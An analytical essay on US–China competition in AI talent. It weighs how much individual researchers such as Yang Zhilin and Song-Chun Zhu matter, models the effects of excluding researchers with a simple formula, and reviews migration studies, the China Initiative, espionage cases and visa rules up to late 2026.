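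Several labs also tend to reach the same result at about the same time. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day in January 2025 that DeepSeek released R1, and it had also used reinforcement learning to train its model to reason at length. DeepSeek's staff did excellent work, but they brought the first Chinese model of this kind forward by very little, because China would have had one that week without them. If DeepSeek had never existed, the bigger loss would have been R1's open weights.

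Computing power is now the most likely equivalent of the slower job in the missile example. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, which an American rule has restricted since 19 November 2026. A rival, Z.AI, was already late with a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. These forecasts were made days after the rule took effect, and Chinese companies may find ways around it, but the forecasts suggest that another gifted researcher would not fix the main problem.

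However, an AI researcher can ease a hardware shortage by finding a better training method that lets a lab do the same work with fewer chips, whereas Qian had no formula that would let China do without a fuel plant. In the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If this is true, the people behind that design saved their company computing power as well as research time. Researchers who can do this remain valuable when chips are scarce, and may become more valuable.

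### What the pay offers show

American companies have acted as if individual researchers matter a great deal. In the summer of 2025, the New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had made Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, an offer that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that account.

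Such offers are evidence that informed buyers, with their own money at stake, expect large differences between researchers. High spending on computing also helps explain the offers. If a company spends $50 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes it 1% more productive is worth $500 million a year. At a Chinese lab with a tenth of that budget, the same 1% gain would be worth $50 million a year, but the percentage may be what matters in a race.

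A researcher's pay is a poor measure of their value to a country. A company may pay partly to keep someone away from a competitor or to reassure investors, and when a researcher moves from one Californian company to another, the United States gains little. Employers can also misjudge a researcher's value, since they have to set pay before they see the work.

### Two returnees

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that Apple wanted to hire him, even offering him a job in Beijing, and that he could have had research posts at Stanford or MIT. Nobody forced him to leave the US, but he went back to China. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled him saying that he would always regret not trying to start a company.

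As a student, Yang helped write the paper on Transformer-XL, a way for language models to handle longer texts. The paper was a real technical contribution, but it was public, so researchers in China could have read it even if he had stayed in America. His return added a company, Moonshot. Three years after its founding, its team of about 300 produced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that commentators ranked alongside the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without Yang, many of those 300 people would presumably have worked for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.AI, so China would have lost only part of what Moonshot achieved.

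Song-Chun Zhu's life looks more like Qian's. He spent 28 years in the United States, became a well-known professor of computer vision at UCLA, and returned in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with state support. He also advises the government as a member of China's national political consultative body. In 2023 he proposed there that China give general AI the priority it once gave to "two bombs, one satellite", the official name for the nuclear, missile and space programmes in which Qian worked.

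But Zhu has not set the direction of Chinese AI as Qian did for missiles. In an interview that CSET translated as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that Americans have promoted the idea that data, computing power and chips are barriers other countries cannot overcome. He wants China to try several approaches at once, including models of human cognition and systems that learn from small amounts of data, but the country's best-known labs have kept training large language models. Zhu may yet prove right, but so far the younger man, with much less American experience, has had a more visible effect.

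### An organiser or an inventor

Qian's closest counterpart in AI is probably someone who can assemble a team, choose its direction and get it the resources it needs. This doesn't have to be someone who returned from abroad. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, studied in China at Zhejiang University, and his hedge fund bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. Those chips may have mattered as much to DeepSeek as any single idea in its papers.

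Still, an AI founder is unlikely to affect when a national programme starts as much as Qian did. In 1956 China had one missile academy, and its leaders were deciding what to build. Today it has several strong labs and a government that has treated AI as a national priority since 2017. An inventor could matter more than any organiser by finding a method that nobody else was close to. Labs have often released similar work at about the same time, which suggests that such discoveries are uncommon, though this evidence excludes anything labs have kept secret.

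AI systems now do part of the research themselves. They have taken over more of the programming than of the choice of what to try, so a researcher known mainly for fast, skilful implementation has become easier to replace, while someone with good judgement about which experiments to run can direct far more work than before. But automated researchers also need chips, and in a lab as short of computing as Moonshot expected to be in November 2026, they speed up work that was already waiting for hardware. Good judgement would still help such a lab waste less computing on experiments that fail.

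## Whether excluding researchers speeds or slows a rival

A country that excludes a researcher loses that person's work whatever happens next. Its rival gains only if the person goes there and does more for it than they would have done from abroad. Let p be the chance that the person goes to the rival, g the value of their work there, and c what the rival would have received from them abroad, through collaboration or theft. Then:

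rival's gain = p × g − c

The excluding country loses h, the value of the person's work at home. Because g and h are counterfactual values, both are smaller if somebody else could have done the work.

Suppose, for illustration, that g and h are both 1 and c is 0.3. Nobody has measured the real values. If p is 0.7, the rival gains 0.4 and the excluding country loses 1. If p is 0.1, exclusion slows the rival, which loses 0.2, but the excluding country still loses 1, five times as much.

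With these values, the rival gains if more than 30% of the excluded researchers go there. The excluding country improves its relative position only if c exceeds p × g + h. For that, a researcher would have to be worth more to the rival from abroad than to their own employer, which is unlikely for someone who only writes papers with colleagues in Beijing but possible for someone who passes on a whole laboratory's secrets.

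### Who leaves and where they go

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019, and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China, and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true rate of return to China could plausibly be between 5% and 18%.

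Most of these people were free to stay. Since p concerns people who are not, it is probably higher than 0.1. Of the thirteen who left, ten went to China. That is a small sample, but Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, which summarizes research by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, gives a similar proportion across all the sciences. About two-thirds of the Chinese scientists who left America after 2018 moved to China. For a Chinese researcher whom the United States pushes out, 0.7 is therefore a better guess. It may be somewhat too high, because many of those who left had chosen China, and someone who wanted to stay in the West might try London or Toronto first.

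The 10% figure is still useful because the formula assumes the person would otherwise have stayed abroad for good. If they had a 10% chance of going home anyway, the rival could already expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 from them, so its gain at p = 0.7 falls from 0.4 to 0.33.

The Hoover Institution's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) seems to point the other way. It examined the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could trace, 145 (53.5%) had worked only at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

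The two results are compatible because one sample starts with researchers in America and the other with researchers in a Chinese lab. If 1,000 Chinese researchers work in America and 100 of them go home, a survey that follows all 1,000 will show that 10% return. Among researchers in a Chinese lab who had worked in America, a survey can reach only people from those 100, so it will show that almost all returned. The Hoover figures are good evidence that a leading Chinese lab can draw mostly on people with no American training, but poor evidence about whether a researcher now in California will leave. The same sampling problem affects Hoover's finding that people who had spent longer in America were no more likely to stay there. That finding also rests on only 13 people with five or more years in the country.

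Some of the career histories also look wrong. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), the first version of the study, took them from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers that can confuse people who share a name. It lists Wenfeng Liang among the researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, made his career in China. It credits another researcher with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where an atmospheric scientist has the same name. It lists other researchers as working for a children's hospital and a drug company. If these are mix-ups, DeepSeek has even fewer staff with American experience, and a higher home-grown share, than the study reports.

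### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

Newspapers have reported a 30-to-1 ratio as though it compared moves in each direction. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one in China "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes that one as having moved from the United States to China. Readers could easily conclude that hardly any Chinese researchers go home.

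*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) reports that in 2022 there were 46 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States for every American-origin researcher working in China. "Origin" means the country where someone took their first degree. Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua before Carnegie Mellon, therefore counts as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China and is on neither side of the ratio. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree in California and then went home would count as an American-origin researcher in China. The ratio is a reasonable measure of how few Americans work in China, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers have returned.

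The study's more relevant figures show that 69% of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2025, up from 57% three years earlier. Their share of the researchers working in America also rose, by four percentage points. Both shares could rise because Chinese universities now produce so many more of the conference's authors. Ma and Yang also used a much larger sample in 2025 than in 2022, so some of the change may come from the method. The 69% includes both people who never left China and people who came back.

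### What the China Initiative did

The China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage, ran from November 2018 until early 2022. Many of its cases were about researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese affiliations or income while taking American grants. According to Physics World, the department brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, most of which ended in acquittals or hung juries. The department closed the programme because of "perceptions" that it unfairly painted people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

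Xie and colleagues' *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to trace scientists who moved away from the United States. AsAmNews' *Chinese scientists leaving the U.S. as many feel unwelcomed* (2023) gives the yearly totals, which rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after 2018. The prosecutions probably caused some of that growth. They cannot have caused all of it, because departures were already rising before 2018, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the last two years of the data fall in the pandemic.

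The team also surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent. Most intended to stay in America, though 61% had considered leaving and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. Scientists who give up a research project to stay out of trouble reduce h even if they stay in America.

The campaign also damaged Chinese research. In *Scientific Isolation?* (2025), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans to others who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, yearly citations of the first group's work fell by 6% relative to the second's, and the number of papers it published in top journals fell by about 9% on the same comparison. The damage was greatest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. They had not found equally good co-authors elsewhere.

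Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021. They would have published about 72,000 if these collaborations had continued, according to a rough calculation in the same paper. This is the best evidence that breaking ties can slow a rival, and it suggests that c, the benefit China gets from scientists abroad, is substantial. However, the loss across all Chinese papers was only about 4%, and China's output in top journals kept rising. Aghion and colleagues also cite a study with a similar design that found a considerably smaller effect.

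Other economists found that affected life scientists in the United States each suffered losses of similar size. But the total damage was probably larger in China, because 146,000 Chinese researchers had American co-authors in 2018, while 99,000 Americans had Chinese ones. On this measure alone, the policy may have helped America's relative position. The measure leaves out the work of the researchers who moved and took their skills with them.

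### Students who never arrive

Prosecutions and expulsions affect far fewer people than decisions about where to study. The China Initiative reduced the number of Chinese students who enrolled in American doctoral programmes, according to research by Flynn and colleagues that Aghion and colleagues summarise. Chinese enrolment in the United States peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to a brief by Simon (2026) for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank.

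With no American training, such a student has a lower g than an experienced researcher but is also very likely to stay in China. If p is 0.9 and g is 0.7, the rival's expected gain before subtracting c is 0.63, about the same as from an experienced researcher with a 0.7 chance of going there. The United States may lose most of a career's work. Sheehan and Zhuang write that historically about 90% of Chinese students who came for doctorates stayed for the long term.

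The loss is hard to measure because no one records who decided against applying. Ma and Yang think that more Chinese researchers now stay in China both because its AI industry offers good jobs and because American visa rules have tightened, but their data cannot separate the two reasons. Even if the United States dropped every restriction, many students might still prefer to stay in China.

Companies that cannot bring skilled workers in may also hire them abroad. In 2004 the United States sharply cut the annual limit on H-1B visas, its main visa for skilled workers. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies that had relied on these visas then hired more people at their foreign subsidiaries, especially in China, India and Canada. In this case the employer keeps the work, so h does not fall to zero, but the researcher trains colleagues in another country.

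Such a subsidiary can still benefit the United States. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) recounts that Kaiming He did the work behind ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. The ResNet paper is the most cited of this century by Nature's count. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. Any estimate of what the United States loses by excluding Chinese researchers has to include people who became famous before they arrived.

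### Leaving by choice, and China's own restrictions

Some researchers, such as Yang Zhilin, returned to China for reasons that have little to do with American policy. Others resent their treatment but do not go to China. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, partly because of Anthropic's public statements about China.

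The ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. This might mean that the best people are the most likely to return, or only that returnees can rise faster in China than in California.

China also restricts researchers' movement. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. China has also introduced a new visa for foreign scientists and offered them large grants.

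Chinese travel limits can reduce the number of researchers who reach America, so a fall in arrivals does not by itself show that American policy has changed. The limits may also hurt China. Researchers who cannot attend foreign conferences learn less from people there, and a Chinese scientist in America may hesitate to go home if leaving again could be difficult.

*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at RSIS, a Singapore research school, who expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. If Li is right, both countries lose know-how they would have learned from each other, and counts of well-known returnees miss most of that loss.

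### The security case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion can point out that c has no natural upper limit. A scientist's own work may be worth 1, but a scientist with access to a laboratory's files can give away the work of hundreds of colleagues, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to help the state's intelligence services, and officials can pressure relatives at home, so even a researcher with no wish to spy may be pushed to do so.

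Even a low rate of spying can make exclusion hurt the rival more than the excluding country. Suppose one excluded researcher in a hundred would have passed on secrets worth 100 times a normal researcher's work. That raises the average c by 1, to 1.3. At p = 0.1, the rival now loses 1.2 for each person excluded, while the excluding country loses 1. At p = 0.7, the rival loses 0.6, so the excluding country still loses more, but the difference is much smaller than before.

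Legal collaboration strengthens the argument. In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) found that the prominent returnees they studied had worked with Chinese institutions for years while abroad. Gao, an expert in the mechanics of materials, spent about forty years outside China, mostly at American universities. During that time he held posts at Chinese institutes, worked with American nuclear weapons laboratories, and trained more than twenty people who later became leading figures in Chinese research. Duan Luming helped set up a quantum research centre at Tsinghua in 2010 while he was a professor at Michigan. The Chinese government has encouraged such arrangements since at least 2001.

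By this account, China may not want all its scientists back. Hannas and colleagues cite a study of a Chinese recruitment programme for young scientists, which found that those who turned down an award had been more productive than those who accepted. Another study found that the recipients published 30% less after they returned. Paper counts can miss applied or secret work, so their value to China may have fallen by less than that. But if g were 0.7 and c were 0.6, a 70% chance of return would give the rival 0.49 − 0.6 = −0.11, a small loss. Pushing such people out could then slow China slightly, even though most of them went there.

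The paper nevertheless recommends keeping these scientists through higher salaries, faster citizenship for top researchers, clear rules on what people may share, and an end to prosecutions for marginal infractions. For someone like Gao, h is large, and only part of c was a loss to the United States because Gao's links with China also produced joint papers that American scientists could read and use.

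The spying argument is harder to answer, but it applies to people with access to valuable secrets, and most students and many professors have none. Few people at a frontier lab need to copy model weights or read every unpublished result, so a lab can restrict and monitor that access, and it would lose much less by doing so than by excluding a whole nationality. American export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so a company may need a licence to do it. These measures sometimes fail, as when Ding copied Google's files despite its security controls. Exclusion by nationality can fail too, and it would not have stopped Fuchs.

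Theft also accounts for only part of Chinese labs' progress. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation campaigns were serious, but that the labs had also made real innovations of their own. If Chan is right, blocking every leak through researchers in America would slow China less than the spying cases suggest.

The United States would also lose a lot of talent. According to an Economist analysis reported by 凤凰网, 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. A leaked list suggested that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Brookings mentions Jing Li, a core member of the OpenAI teams behind the image generator DALL·E and the video generator Sora, who studied physics at Peking University before taking a doctorate at MIT. American companies could replace some of these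 people, but probably not quickly or with equally good researchers.

The security argument justifies keeping some people away from particular secrets. It seems too weak to justify excluding Chinese AI researchers in general, unless spying is much more common, or much harder to prevent, than the known cases suggest.

### American rules in late 2026

A proclamation that Donald Trump signed in May 2020 still bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States. It applies to people with ties to institutions that American officials believe support the Chinese military, and exempts undergraduates and permanent residents. The Biden administration kept it. In November 2026 Damien Ma urged its repeal in the Washington Post, arguing that America's progress in AI depends heavily on researchers from China.

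Other policies have been inconsistent. In August 2025, three months after the State Department's announcement about revoking Chinese students' visas, Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The next month he imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for a year, on new H-1B applications for workers outside the country. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported that the administration had made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. A large company can pay $100,000 for someone it values in the millions, but a start-up or a university laboratory may not be able to.

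The conference data cannot yet show the effect of these changes because, as IANS notes, many of the researchers in the 2025 sample probably decided to go to America several years earlier. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports an early warning from Stanford researchers, who found that the flow of technology experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle. The effect on top research will take longer to appear, since a doctoral student who gave up on an American visa in 2025 would probably not have finished the degree until 2030 or later.
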